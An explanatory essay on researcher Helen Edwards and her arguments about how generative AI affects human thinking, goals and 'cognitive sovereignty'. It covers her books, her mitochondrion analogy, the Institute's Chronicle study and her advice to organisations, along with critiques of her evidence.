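# Helen Edwards on how AI changes human thinking, agency and decision-making

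## Who is Helen Edwards, and how did she come to study what AI does to thinking?

Helen Edwards is a researcher and writer on artificial intelligence. She and Dave Edwards co-founded the Artificiality Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how people change when they work with AI. Her central claim is that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text or images on request, can do people's thinking for them, and that people readily let them. She sees no harm in this while people still set their own goals. When they stop setting those goals, they "drift", her word for gradually losing hold of one's own aims and views without choosing to. She calls the opposite condition "cognitive sovereignty", the ability to remain the author of one's own thinking while using AI. In Pondering AI's *Minding Our Minds with Helen and Dave Edwards*, a podcast interview with Kimberly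 Nevala, she said she uses "human authorship" for the same thing because it is a softer term.

### From power companies to an AI institute

Edwards came to the subject from the electricity business. According to Delaney and Lauf in *Quartz has acquired Intelligentsia.ai, an artificial intelligence research firm*, she led innovation and technology strategy at two New Zealand companies, Meridian Energy and Transpower, and at the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric. Her responsibilities included renewables, electric vehicles and smart grids, which are power networks that use sensors and software to match supply to demand.

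Edwards attributes her outlook to temperament. She told Pondering AI that her brain is "wired for process", so she cares less about how an AI system scores on a benchmark than about what happens on the way to an output. She describes the meeting of people and AI as a complex system, and she is wary of predicting where it will go.

Her first AI company was Intelligentsia.ai, a San Francisco firm she founded with Dave Edwards, who had marketed software at Apple and Macromedia and analysed technology companies at Morgan Stanley. The firm sold business executives an annual subscription to research reports, company profiles and a newsletter. Quartz, a business news site owned by Atlantic Media, according to Adweek, bought the firm in its first acquisition. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* carried a report of the sale dated 18 January 2017. Both founders then wrote for Quartz, and she was still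 doing so in 2020.

They started Artificiality in 2019. In May 2024, Edwards and Edwards still described it on their podcast's home page, *Artificiality*, as a "research and services business". It published essays and a podcast, and sold companies advice on AI strategy and managing change. The two called themselves "meta-researchers", meaning that they drew together other people's findings from fields as different as neuroscience and design. Much of what she says about the mind still rests on work by psychologists and biologists. Her own data came later, from the Chronicle, the Institute's long-running study of how people experience AI in their work and lives.

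The business had become an institute by January 2025, when Dave Edwards referred to "my institute" in *We can be transformed if the integration of synthetic and organic intelligence* (2025). The publishing platform Ghost lists it as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. The institute publishes a journal and holds a yearly summit in Bend, Oregon. The podcast continues under the name *Stay Human*. By February 2026 both founders were also visiting researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Artificiality with Helen & Dave Edward* (2026).

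The founders are married and work together, which makes it harder to tell who thought of what. Dave Edwards told Pondering AI that they sometimes remember differently whose idea something was, and that they do not much mind. He said that she usually reads widely and connects things, and he turns the result into a story that other people can follow. Some ideas do appear under one name. In his 2025 essay, he describes the "intimacy economy", in which people trade personal context for more capable AI, and hopes for AI systems that would serve as "minds for our minds". When Helen Edwards speaks for herself, she gives the account of offloading and drift.

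### *Make Better Decisions*

Their first book together, *Make Better Decisions* (Edwards and Edwards, 2022), came out on 29 September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. It offers 228 pages of practical advice built around 50 "nudges". Edwards and Edwards start from the observation that every decision contains a prediction. Someone who takes a job is implicitly predicting that she will like it and that the company will last. Data ought to improve such predictions, but when the data are confusing or too complex to be meaningful, people fall back on intuition. In its description of the book, Bitterbrush Press calls the result an "evolutionary mismatch" between how people think and how machines help them decide.

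The Edwardses use each nudge to ask the reader to notice an automatic, effortless judgement and consider whether to trust it in that situation. This is close to the reverse of a nudge in behavioural economics, which usually means a change to the setting of a choice. For example, when a canteen puts fruit at eye level, more people take it, including those who never notice the arrangement. The Edwardses' nudges would apply to a manager who has thirty figures on each of two job candidates, gives up on the figures and picks the one who "feels right". That feeling may carry real information if she has hired for the post many times and seen how the hires turned out. If she has never hired for it, the feeling may only reflect that one candidate reminds her of herself. The book is meant to help in both cases, so it doesn't warn against gut feeling in general.

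All this assumes that noticing is a skill people can learn. Barbara Tversky, a psychologist at Stanford and Columbia, praised the book's authors for having "distilled the numerous disparate phenomena into a practical guide". She was judging the book as a digest of research. Only a comparison of readers with non-readers could show whether it helps people make better decisions. Edwards has since sounded less sure that the skill is easy to pass on. In 2026 she called it "a devil to teach" in a conversation that Charley Johnson summarised in *She spent hours thinking with Claude*.

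In the book, Edwards and Edwards also argued that AI makes human judgement more valuable, contrary to the prediction that it would make human decisions obsolete. Helen Edwards still believes this, but she now also worries about whether people will maintain that judgement.

### Offloading, metacognition and sensemaking

Three terms from psychology and the study of organisations carry most of her argument.

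*Cognitive offloading* is using something outside the head to reduce mental work, such as a shopping list to help with memory or a calculator to do arithmetic. Edwards' examples include pencil and paper, the calculator and the iPhone, and she is positive about all of them.

*Metacognition* is noticing and judging one's own thinking. A student who closes the textbook because she feels she knows the chapter has made a metacognitive judgement, which may be wrong. The nudges in *Make Better Decisions* are exercises in metacognition.

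*Sensemaking* is working out what a confusing situation means and how to describe it, alone or with others. When a shop's takings fall, the owners have to settle on a description of the problem before they can calculate anything. The problem might be the prices, the new car park across town, or just a wet spring.

Edwards treats generative AI as different from earlier tools such as the calculator. A calculator takes over a step in a problem that somebody has already described, while a chatbot can also supply the description, in fluent prose that sounds much like the user's own thinking. Users would then need metacognition to recognize how much they have handed over.

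Helen Edwards spent hours using Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, to develop material for a workshop based on the Chronicle. According to Johnson, she felt productive and energised throughout. Two hours before the session, Dave Edwards asked what she was going to present. She had about twenty dimensions and a checklist, but she could not explain them. "I was so tangled that I couldn't even see the tangle," she told Pondering AI. Dave pointed out that she kept coming back to three things, each of which could be high or low, and suggested drawing them as the three axes of a cube.

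In the terms above, she had offloaded some of her sensemaking without noticing, which was a failure of metacognition. This is a single anecdote, told to illustrate her thesis, and people also made confused slides before chatbots existed. But she felt productive the whole time. If people can feel they are making progress without understanding their material, then their own impressions are poor evidence of what AI is doing to them, and the same caution applies to research that relies on self-reports.

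### What she took from the psychologists

Well before generative AI, psychologists knew that people can feel they understand something without being able to explain it. Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, wrote about this with Philip Fernbach in *The Knowledge Illusion*, which Leeds Business Insights' *Shattering the Knowledge Illusion* (2022) dates to 2017. Most people use pens and toilets daily and believe they can explain how they work, but they cannot. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002 by asking people to rate how well they understood various devices, write a full explanation of how each one worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower because trying to explain had shown people what they did not know. Dave Edwards' question before the workshop had the same effect,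 and Johnson recommends trying to explain the result to someone close to you as a test after a productive stretch with AI.

Sloman's explanation of the illusion matters as much to Edwards as the illusion itself. People confuse what they know with what is available to them, because human intelligence has always depended on knowledge kept elsewhere. unSILOed's *Episode 55*, an interview with Sloman, places the key to our intelligence in "the people and things around us". On this view, offloading is how a species of limited individuals got to the moon. The view doesn't imply that a mind is healthy only when it works unaided, and Edwards doesn't believe that either. "Humans have never done anything alone," she told Pondering AI. Her narrower worry is that someone who has spent an afternoon with a chatbot may not be able to say which of the ideas were hers, whereas someone who relies on a plumber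 knows that the knowledge belongs to the plumber.

In her 2019 book *Mind in Motion*, Tversky argues that spatial thinking is the foundation of abstract thought, and that when a thought becomes too much for the mind to hold, people put it into the world as gestures, sketches and diagrams. Sketching is also offloading, but the person drawing has to decide what goes where, and so keeps thinking. The cube, for example, held less than the twenty dimensions did, but arranging the material in space made it intelligible.

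Tania Lombrozo, a Princeton psychologist whom Edwards also interviewed, studies why some explanations satisfy people more than others. In a 2007 article, *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, she described experiments in which people read about a sick alien with two symptoms. Either one disease had caused both symptoms, or the alien had two diseases. People preferred the single disease. Even when told how common each disease was, they needed disproportionately strong odds before they would accept the pair, so they were partly relying on simplicity where they should have relied on probability. The experiments did not involve chatbots, but they suggest one reason to be careful with a tool that can produce a tidy explanation of almost anything, which is that finding an explanation satisfying is weak evidence that it is true.

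Two of these psychologists, Sloman and Tversky, reviewed the Chronicle research, along with the designer Don Norman. Sloman also advises the Institute, and *Stay Human* notes that his February 2026 appearance on the podcast was his third. Edwards says the reviewers pushed back and that getting the research out took months. Their involvement is a reason to take the work seriously, but it leaves them poorly placed to judge it independently.

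### How the question changed

In early 2020, the Edwardses' podcast was mostly about AI systems, and it discussed people mainly as the subjects of decisions made by algorithms. The episode notes collected in *Explore every episode of the podcast Artificiality* include several programmes on bias, company ethics and explainability, which is the problem of explaining an AI system's decisions in a way people can follow. A March episode compared two kinds of explanation. If a bank's software refuses a loan, a "principal reason" explanation gives the applicant the main factors in the refusal, while a "counterfactual" explanation tells her what would have had to be different for her to get the money. A week later, Dave Edwards interviewed Helen Edwards about her Quartz article, "Are AI ethicists making any difference?"

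In *Make Better Decisions* (2022), that person had become a decision-maker who was surrounded by data and algorithms and needed better habits. The technology was still separate from the decision-maker, who could consult or overrule it.

Generative AI blurred that line, and the Edwardses did not treat this as bad news at first. In February 2024 they interviewed Doug Belshaw, who had questioned ChatGPT over 24 hours about a flood report before deciding on a house. Their notes present this as a sign of the "creative potential" of such tools. The following month, with the educator Angel Acosta, they asked whether handing mental tasks to AI might free up room for mindfulness, and whether it might also threaten people's sense of self. By December 2025 their emphasis had settled on AI's effects on people, and their keynote for an online conference was subtitled "What AI Is Doing To Us, Not Just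 For Us". *Stay Human*, a notice by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ of a talk they gave in April 2026, presents their current question in everyday terms, as one about the tasks people stop doing and the thinking they stop practising.

Edwards dates this interest earlier than the catalogue suggests. She told Pondering AI about conversations with Stephen Fleming, a British neuroscientist who studies metacognition, which she believes took place before ChatGPT came out. She learned from them that people respond to a machine according to how intelligent or intentional it seems to them, whatever it is in fact. She thinks the evidence that "we have invented an intelligence" is close to overwhelming. Many researchers would dispute that, but her claims about users do not depend on it, since people can hand over their reasoning to a text predictor as easily as to a mind.

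She has worked through the newer question in two books serialized in the Institute's journal. The first is *The Artificiality, AI Culture, and Why the Future Will Be Co-Evolution*, which the podcast *Beauty at Work* credits to her alone. The Edwardses use "artificiality" to mean the merging of human life with synthetic systems that take part in making meaning. "Co-evolution" refers to the biology on which she bases her longer-term fears. The second book, *Staying Human: Authoring Your Mind in the Age of AI*, also called *Stay Human*, came out in weekly chapters during 2026 and is free to anyone who registers. It includes the story of the workshop and the cube.

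## Why does she think people hand their thinking to AI, and what could they lose?

In her Pondering AI interview with Kimberly Nevala, Edwards argued at length that people hand their thinking to AI out of an ordinary habit of saving mental effort, and that they could lose the power to set their own goals as a result. She claims that AI makes far more thinking easy to hand over, that people lose track of their goals in long sessions with it, and that a partner who still sets goals will absorb one who has stopped. Purpose, culture and having to answer to other people counteract this. The early steps of her argument are easy to accept, but the later ones rest on an analogy with cell biology that proves much less than she takes from it.

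### Saving effort

Edwards thinks people have a "biological imperative" to offload their thinking, because offloading is efficient. If they followed it, she says, they would offload as much as they could to their tools. She describes this evolutionary pull as "making ourselves as dumb as we possibly can" while still surviving and passing on our genes.

This is too strong as a description of people, because they sometimes choose effort. They do crosswords, and the Edwardses moved to Bend for the mountain biking, as they explained in The Developing Life Podcast's *Examining AI Through The Human Lens with Helen and Dave Edwards*. Edwards's view allows for this, since she thinks people also want meaning and will work for it. Her argument requires only that people usually skip effort they see no point in, and most jobs involve plenty of that.

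Generative AI can take over more of our thinking than a calculator can because it imitates human thinking closely. Helen Edwards says the "fidelity" of the offloading is so high that "we'll take that trade". Dave Edwards (2025) writes that older software followed explicit instructions, whereas AI now infers what the user wants. A spreadsheet does nothing until someone types a formula. If a manager asks a chatbot to "help with the Henderson account", it will pick a task, perhaps writing a friendly email, and she may send the email without having decided whether she wants to keep the client.

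Dave Edwards also told Pondering AI that earlier media, from books to social feeds, carried messages that people had made, and that generative AI is the first medium to make its own. Nevala pointed out that some people think these systems only compress and rearrange what humans wrote. Helen Edwards's argument about offloading thinking to AI doesn't depend on who is right.

### Goals and the endless chat

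Edwards argues that people need goals because they will die. Their time is limited, so they have to choose how to spend it. An hour with a child is an hour not spent exercising, reading or cooking, and a goal helps a person judge whether the hour was well spent. If we could do everything all of the time, she asks, what would be the reason to have a goal? She thinks people lose track of their goals when they chat with an AI because the chat has no natural end, so they never have to decide what it is for.

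The philosophical part of this argument claims more than Edwards needs. Someone with unlimited time could still want to prove a theorem or see her daughter happy, so scarcity can't be the only source of goals. The user's time is also still limited, even if the chat can go on forever.

A chat with AI has no natural stopping point. A meeting ends when the next group needs the room, and a colleague gets tired or asks what the question was, but a chatbot will keep producing new versions. It therefore seems more plausible that working with AI removes many of the interruptions that make people ask what they are doing. Edwards' confusion over her workshop fits this well, since it lasted until her husband interrupted. Researchers could test the idea by giving some users a fixed finishing time and others none, then asking both groups what they had been trying to do. Edwards did not offer an experiment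 of this kind in the interview.

### The mitochondrion

Edwards says that AI could, in the long run, leave people in the same position as the mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy. A mitochondrion "doesn't get to choose its own goal", she says. Mitochondria descend from a free-living bacterium that a single-celled organism engulfed but did not digest about two billion years ago, according to *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*. Over time, many of the bacterium's genes disappeared or moved into the host's genome, and human mitochondria now carry the instructions for only 13 proteins.

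The comparison is still useful because each partner came to depend on the other in a different way. *Mitochondria at the extremes* describes the host as coming to rely on the mitochondrion for energy, while "executive control" passed to the host. Handing over energy production did not harm the host. A person who has AI do the typing is roughly in the host's position, while a person who lets AI decide what is worth writing is closer to the mitochondrion's. Edwards wants to make this distinction between handing over work and handing over the choice of goals.

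She also draws from it the general rule that the partner "who gets subsumed" is the one that loses the ability to set its own goals. The biology doesn't support the rule very well. *Mitochondria at the extremes* calls it a matter of debate whether the host conquered the bacterium or the bacterium invaded the host. According to *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes*, central control evolved as the partners grew more dependent on each other, so the loss of control came after they joined and doesn't explain why they did. Close partnerships can also stop well short of absorption. Legumes such as peas house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, and *The Symbiosome* considers why those bacteria have not become permanent parts of the plant's cells, as mitochondria did.

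The bigger difficulty is the mechanism, because mitochondria came about through natural selection acting on many generations of cells that reproduced together with the bacteria living inside them. Paul Rainey of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology takes the idea of a human–AI merger seriously. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he argued that it would require children to inherit the interactions between people and AI that affect survival and reproduction. He thought this feasible, since a society could copy the parents' AI onto a device for each child. Selection could then favour some human–AI pairs over others.

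Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, gives the same warning as Edwards and also uses the example of mitochondria. Nothing in evolutionary theory, he writes, guarantees that the species that starts such a merger will end up in charge of it. But he also says that today's large language models do not reproduce; companies retrain and update them. These models can change the conditions in which people evolve, much as tools and language have done, without forming a new individual with their users. His nearest-term example is a company that stores its routines and know-how in an AI system that others could copy to start similar companies. The market might then begin to select among these combinations of firm and AI, and such firms would tend to keep the employees who complied with the AI's routines. This is close to what Edwards fears and doesn't require children to inherit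 anything, though companies would have to start reproducing, which they don't ordinarily do.

Even a full merger in Rainey's sense might not produce the loss of mind that worries Edwards. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human–AI combination could acquire some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation before it counted as a single thinker.

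Edwards told Nevala that her view might sound like "bonkers sci-fi" but that current biology supports it. Rainey's work supports her insofar as a serious biologist considers the outcome possible. But it gives no reason to think that someone who drifts during an afternoon with Claude, and can still close the laptop, has taken the first step towards that outcome. Edwards could reply that culture changes faster than genes, and that a generation that never learned to plan essays can't easily go back to planning them. That may be true, but the evidence would have to come from schools and workplaces.

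### Does AI have to be intelligent?

Nevala was not persuaded that these systems think, and she asked whether the Edwardses' findings would hold if they don't. Helen Edwards believes that AI is intelligent, and she bases her thesis on the study of "diverse intelligences" associated with Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University. In *Non-neural intelligence*, a summary of one of his talks, Levin says that biological intelligence is far older than neurons and that his laboratory studies how cells and tissues solve problems. Chartable's *Why Intelligence Isn't Limited To Brains* defines his idea of the "cognitive light cone" as "the scope of goals a system can pursue". A bacterium might pursue nearby sugar, while a person might plan for grandchildren she will never meet. The idea helps to explain why Edwards cares more about goals than about skills. By Levin's measure, someone who produces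 twice as much but no longer decides what the work is for has a smaller mind than before.

Such a broad definition of intelligence creates a problem for her argument, though. If a piece of tissue can count as intelligent, we can't conclude that a chatbot has goals that could replace its user's just because it is intelligent. Her warning about absorption depends on a partner that sets goals, and the obvious candidate today is the company that runs the chatbot. Dave Edwards raises this concern in his essay, warning that firms may mine people's most personal information for profit. People could lose their goals to an advertiser in this way, without any evolutionary change, even if the chatbot had no goals of its own.

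Answering Nevala, Helen Edwards said she had learned from Stephen Fleming that what matters is how intelligent or conscious the machine seems to people. She then said that AI changes people's thinking whether or not they consider it intelligent, and that their experience is "kind of uncorrelated" with that opinion. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if perception is what matters, people who perceive the machine differently should respond to it differently.

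Fleming has since helped to run an experiment on this, reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025). The researchers asked 410 American adults 40 times which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so it was about as accurate as they were, at 62%. When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58% of the time, and their final answers were no more accurate than their initial ones. Separately, they rated how capable ChatGPT was of various mental states.

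People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Those who thought it more capable of feelings took it slightly less often, and the researchers found strong evidence that people who thought it more conscious were not more likely to follow its advice. So Edwards is right that perceived intelligence matters, but wrong to list perceived consciousness with it, at least for advice of this kind. "Uncorrelated" is also wrong for taking advice. The study shows a correlation on a quiz about populations, and Colombatto and her co-authors note that perceived feelings might matter more in advice about relationships.

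Part of what she said may still hold, because what people say about AI may be a poor guide to how they react to it. Someone who calls a chatbot a glorified autocomplete may still defer to it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that users ascribe beliefs and intentions to systems they acknowledge have none, especially when the systems use language and respond to what the user does. Similarly, Colombatto and colleagues found that participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general but did not follow its advice more.

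Another advantage of Edwards's argument from goals is that it doesn't require AI to be bad at anything. In a 2016 study of American jobs, she and her husband looked for the work that would be hardest to automate. Their main conclusion, which they were still defending on The Developing Life Podcast, was that AI learns from historical data and so "can never handle truly unpredictable, truly novel situations". AI systems have since produced too much original work for people to assume that novel work is safe from automation. This doesn't undermine her later argument, because even if a machine could solve every problem it was given, someone would still have to decide which problems were worth solving.

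### What pushes the other way

Edwards thinks people can resist the drive to save effort because they want their lives to matter, live in cultures that give them purposes, and have to account for themselves to others. A consultant who has to defend a recommendation to a client, for example, has an added reason to understand it. Edwards said her tangled workshop material "all made sense to Claude", but it made no sense to the humans she was making it for. Her advice therefore includes accountability as well as awareness and agency.

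She also calls AI a "cultural technology", one that changes how people think and how they "show up for other people". Language is an earlier example. Rainey describes it as arising within human populations, passing between generations through learning, and becoming essential to how people think and act together. A technology that changes culture in this way makes culture a less dependable defence than Edwards suggests. If AI drafts both the consultant's recommendation and the client's questions about it, the two may no longer need to understand what they are discussing. Edwards's defence depends on people handling some of these exchanges themselves, but the wish to save effort applies there too.

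She hopes culture will supply ideas such as the "right to a future tense", which she explains as not having a predictive system narrow one's choices. She connected it with human rights thinking in the EU, but the phrase comes from the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff. Skinner-Thompson's *Reclaiming the Right to Future Tense* takes its title from the phrase and discusses Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, about companies that harvest personal data. According to USQ's glossary *The Language of Shoshana Zuboff*, the right rests on free will and "the openness of the future". The European link probably comes from Zuboff's admiration for European law. In *The Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism*, she called Europe's "Right to be Forgotten" an early milestone in the response to these companies.

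The borrowing changes the idea somewhat. Zuboff has an opponent in mind, a company that profits from people's behaviour, and a right is something one person can hold against another. But a user can drift without an opponent, narrowing her own future by accepting the first plan a chatbot offers, even if the company behind it wants only her subscription. Law can do little about that habit, though it might restrain the company.

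### What caution costs

Nevala suggested that many listeners would hear transhumanism in this, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. "We are not transhumanists," Edwards answered, and she turned to mortality, which she sees as the source of human values and a transhumanist would see as a problem to solve. The confusion is understandable, because a few minutes earlier she had raised the possibility that people and machines might together become "something completely new". Dave Edwards writes in his 2025 essay that the change will not come from transcending biology, but he also foresees a "new form of distributed consciousness" and says that resisting the integration of human and machine is not the answer. The couple value human limits more than transhumanists do, but some of their forecasts sound similar.

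Helen Edwards ends by arguing for precaution. She says people should get their relationship with AI right at the start because it may soon become hard to change. If the systems turn out to be "just stochastic parrots", programs that string words together without understanding them, she thinks the precaution will have done no harm. She wishes someone had made this argument more loudly when social media began.

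This argument doesn't hold as she puts it, because caution has drawbacks whether or not AI is intelligent. A small charity that avoids chatbots may not apply for a grant because it has nobody to write the application. Edwards herself values social media for getting rid of gatekeepers, and stricter rules at the start might have kept some of them in place. She also underestimates the harm a parrot could do, since people can hand over their reasoning to a parrot too.

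So the bet she describes depends on how much people give up for each precaution and how hard the damage would be to undo, rather than on whether AI is intelligent. Writing down what one wants before opening a chatbot takes a minute, so it would be worth doing even if the risk of drift were small. Keeping AI out of a school or a company means giving up much more, and justifying that would take much better evidence than a comparison with mitochondria.

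## What did her own research find, and what does she advise?

Edwards' own evidence comes from the Chronicle, the Institute's study of people who use AI. She and Dave Edwards conclude, fairly hopefully, that the most skilled users tend to gain more control over their own thinking. People who only judge AI output right or wrong risk losing touch with what they know. She advises people to notice what the AI is doing, choose its role deliberately, and stay answerable to other people. The Chronicle gives people useful words for their experiences with AI, but it can't show that AI caused the changes or how common they are.

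### How the Institute gathered the accounts

The Institute set out its findings in *How We Think and Live with AI: Early Patterns of Human Adaptation*. When the podcast *Beauty at Work* publicized its conversation with the Edwardses, it said they had analysed "over 1,000 interviews". "Interviews" may be loose wording, because the podcast's host, the sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan, describes the Institute's method as "story-based research", and people can also tell their stories in a workshop or a written post.

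The difference matters because an interviewer can ask what happened next, while a written account contains only what the writer thought worth telling. People also tend to tell stories about striking events rather than routine ones, such as using ChatGPT to tidy up emails, so a collection of volunteered stories would make dramatic changes look more common than they are.

Edwards used AI tools for much of the analysis, "as almost a CPU for the data", she told Pondering AI. The human reviewers then challenged the results. This is a reasonable way to handle a thousand accounts, but language models are trained on a lot of writing about identity and meaning, and might find those themes in almost any set of stories. Expert reviewers can judge whether the themes make sense, but to test whether the software sorted the stories correctly, someone has to sort a sample by hand without seeing its answers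 and then compare the two. Edwards did not mention such a check in the interview.

Pondering AI also calls the Chronicle a "longitudinal research program". In psychology, that usually means studying the same people several times, which can show whether a person's confidence fell before or after they began to rely on AI. Edwards said only that the research took place "over many years". If the Institute collected stories from new people each year, the stories could have changed because the AI systems improved or because different kinds of people started using them.

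### Blending, bonding and bending

The research found changes in people's thinking, their identity and how they make meaning. Edwards uses both technical and plain terms for her ideas because she believes a technology that changes culture needs language everyone can use. According to Johnson, her plain names for the three changes are blending, bonding and bending.

*Blending* happens when a person can't quite tell which ideas are their own and which came from the AI. *Bonding* happens when the tool starts to shape the person's identity. A copywriter who feels she is no longer good at her job when the chatbot is down has bonded with it to some extent.

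*Bending* is a change in the frameworks a person uses to make sense of the world, including what she believes she can become. The Institute calls the extent of this change *symbolic plasticity*. For example, a nurse who has never thought of herself as technical might build a scheduling app with AI and come to see programming as something people like her do. A less welcome example is a teacher who used to set essays to find out what his students thought but, after a year of AI-written homework, sees an essay as a product to grade.

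Edwards doesn't think any of these changes is bad in itself. But she argues that bending governs the other two, because people's sense of what matters affects what they notice and choose before they are aware of any change. The teacher who now sees essays as products will stop looking for signs of a student's own thinking, and he won't feel that he has given anything up.

This makes the dimensions hard to measure through self-report. Someone who has completely lost track of which ideas are hers may report no problem, so her answers would look like those of someone who never blended. People will mostly report blending after something has interrupted it. Edwards similarly says that, in her experience, awareness often comes late, when people are embarrassed by a glaring error or discover that they no longer know what they think.

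### The cube

These three dimensions are the axes of the cube Dave Edwards suggested before the workshop. Each axis runs from low to high, so the cube has eight corners, each representing a different way of living with AI.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist spends a month with a chatbot writing a policy on storing medicines. By the end she can't say whether the main ideas were hers, so her blending is high. Her bonding is low, because she wouldn't mind if the hospital withdrew the chatbot. Her bending is also low, since she still thinks a good policy is one that prevents mistakes on the ward. She is fairly safe because she has kept her standard for judging the policy, so she can reject a bad idea whether it came from her or the chatbot.

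Now suppose that during the month she has come to think a good policy is complete and well organised, as chatbot prose nearly always seems to be. Only her bending has changed, from low to high, but she has lost the standard she would have used to recognise a bad idea. This is why Edwards gives bending more weight than the other two.

The cube drawing is a little misleading here, because a position on one axis of a cube implies nothing about the others. If bending governs blending and bonding, some corners should have many accounts and others almost none. The Institute could check by counting the accounts at each corner. An even spread of 1,000 accounts would put 125 at each, and a very uneven one would support Edwards' claim that the dimensions are connected. The count would also depend on where the researchers drew the line between high and low.

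### Skilled users and checkers

In Product Impact Podcast's *What AI Does to Human Thinking*, Edwards says the research aims to find "what moderates these different outcomes". She wants to know which features of an AI system, or of the user's habits and mindset, lead to good or bad results.

The main finding so far is that the most skilful users tended to strengthen their cognitive sovereignty, according to Beauty at Work. They stayed aware of their choices and of how they "show up for others". Partial use, such as checking whether the machine was right or wrong, could erode expertise.

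A translator who corrects machine drafts all day, for example, needs to know enough to spot mistakes but seldom has to write a sentence from nothing. After two years she may not know whether she still can. Companies often reassure customers that a person checks everything the AI produces. If this problem is common, it undermines that safeguard, because the people checking could slowly lose the knowledge they need to do it well.

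The Chronicle can't establish that it does. Perhaps the skilled users were already experts, and their expertise explains both their good use of AI and their confidence in their own judgement. Employers may also give checking jobs to people with less experience, who had less knowledge to lose. An agency could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some translators to write their own version before seeing the machine's and others only to correct the machine's, then testing both groups without AI six months later.

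A thousand accounts also can't show how common each pattern is, unless the researchers chose the people at random from a known population. People who agree to tell their story to an institute devoted to "staying human" have probably thought about AI more than most. The accounts are better evidence that these experiences occur, and they give other researchers specific patterns to test.

### How three dimensions became twenty

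Edwards could not explain the workshop material she had made with Claude, and her confusion is harder to dismiss because she began with the answer, the three dimensions she already had from the Chronicle. She wanted to "take this to the next level" and show what the dimensions meant for the way people work with AI. Dave Edwards was busy, so she did it with Claude.

She says her mind jumps from A to D, and that she never has to explain the missing steps to Claude because it "just figures out how to come along". A human colleague would probably have got lost and told her. Because nobody asked her to fill in the steps, she ended up with about twenty dimensions. If each could be high or low, there would be more than a million possible combinations, about a thousand for every account in the study.

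Dave Edwards had not helped develop the material, so he needed her to explain it. According to Johnson, he spotted within minutes which three of the twenty dimensions to keep, because he knew how she thinks and what the presentation was for. A stranger could have discovered that she couldn't explain her slides, but would have found it much harder to pick out those three dimensions.

The story also complicates the finding about skill, because Edwards studies this problem professionally and still drifted into it. She describes herself as "very prone to overrelying on these tools". Having to present the work to other people helped her when her knowledge of AI had not, and she now regards accountability to others as the most important part of her advice.

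### Awareness, agency and accountability

Edwards names three conditions for cognitive sovereignty, which in her plainer vocabulary are noticing, choosing and showing up.

*Awareness* means knowing what one is using AI for, and how. Because people automate things so readily, Edwards suggests starting by asking what role one has given the AI. It might be framing a problem, sparking ideas, collaborating or taking over a task entirely. For example, a lawyer who thinks of a chatbot as her collaborator on a contract might realize that she hasn't changed a word of its text for an hour and has in fact handed the task over to it.

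*Agency* is the ability to choose. Edwards says people choose more actively when they keep the stakes in mind and drift when they don't. She also accepts that some choices aren't theirs to make. An employer may ban AI or insist on it, and a user who has built up a long history with ChatGPT can't easily move it to Claude. Someone can be fully aware of a bad arrangement and still be unable to leave it, so willpower alone won't secure cognitive sovereignty.

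*Accountability* means having to answer to other people for what one produces. Edwards doesn't think a person can be the author of their own mind in isolation.

She told Pondering AI that the data are "really quite clear" that these three things help people preserve their authorship, but a moment later she said that they "make up" cognitive sovereignty, which is a different claim. If the three conditions are parts of cognitive sovereignty, people who have them have more of it by definition, and no data could show otherwise. The finding about skilled users has the same weakness if the Institute recognized skill partly by awareness and accountability. The Institute could avoid the problem by asking outside experts to score people's work without knowing how it was made, then checking whether the best work came from people who met the three conditions.

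Amir Konigsberg offers an academic definition of the same term in *Cognitive Sovereignty*. He argues that older ideas such as critical thinking and metacognition each miss part of what is at stake when people habitually think with AI. The abstract defines cognitive sovereignty as the capacity to notice when something is displacing one's thinking, stay connected to how one forms one's beliefs, and tell real reasoning from the impression of having reasoned. The last of these describes Edwards' afternoon with Claude more exactly than anything in her own list.

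But Konigsberg's conditions all concern what goes on in one person's mind, and Edwards adds other people. This helps her with an objection that Konigsberg also takes up, the "extended mind" argument. It holds that a tool someone relies on closely enough, such as a notebook, is part of their mind, so thinking done with Claude could be their own thinking. Edwards doesn't have to settle where the thinking happened, because she can ask whether the person can explain and defend the result to somebody else. This is also much easier to check than whether someone feels connected to their beliefs.

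The Product Impact Podcast credits Edwards with introducing the term "cognitive sovereignty", but it's not clear that she coined it. Edwards and Edwards (2025) used it in *Becoming Synthetic*, a keynote that December. Konigsberg presents the concept as new in his paper, and *Cognitive Sovereignty and Pre-observational Judgement* (Naqvi, 2026) uses it in a policy framework for protecting original thought. They may well have arrived at it separately, since "sovereignty" is an obvious word for control over one's own mind.

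### What she advises organisations to do

A Product Impact Podcast article credits Edwards with three recommendations for companies. It paraphrases all three and also promotes PH1 Research, a consultancy that measures how AI affects product teams, so some of the detail may not be hers.

Her simplest suggestion is to set aside time for working on the hardest problems without AI. This is meant to counter the "median pull", her claim that people who use AI produce more while their work grows more alike. It isn't a ban on AI, which may be good at those problems, according to the article. The drawback is that help is often most valuable on the hardest problems. A team could get most of the benefit by working alone for the first morning and bringing in AI after lunch, when everyone has their own view to compare with AI's output.

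Another recommendation is to track the *override rate*, which is how often people push back on AI-assisted work, reframe it or reject it. Suppose a team receives 200 AI drafts in a month and overrides 30, a rate of 15%. If a year later the rate is 5%, the team may have stopped thinking, or the AI may have improved. A manager could find out which by slipping in a few drafts with known mistakes and counting how many the team catches. Counting reframings separately would also help, because correcting a wrong figure is the right-or-wrong checking that Edwards worries about, whereas telling the AI that it has answered the wrong question requires understanding the problem.

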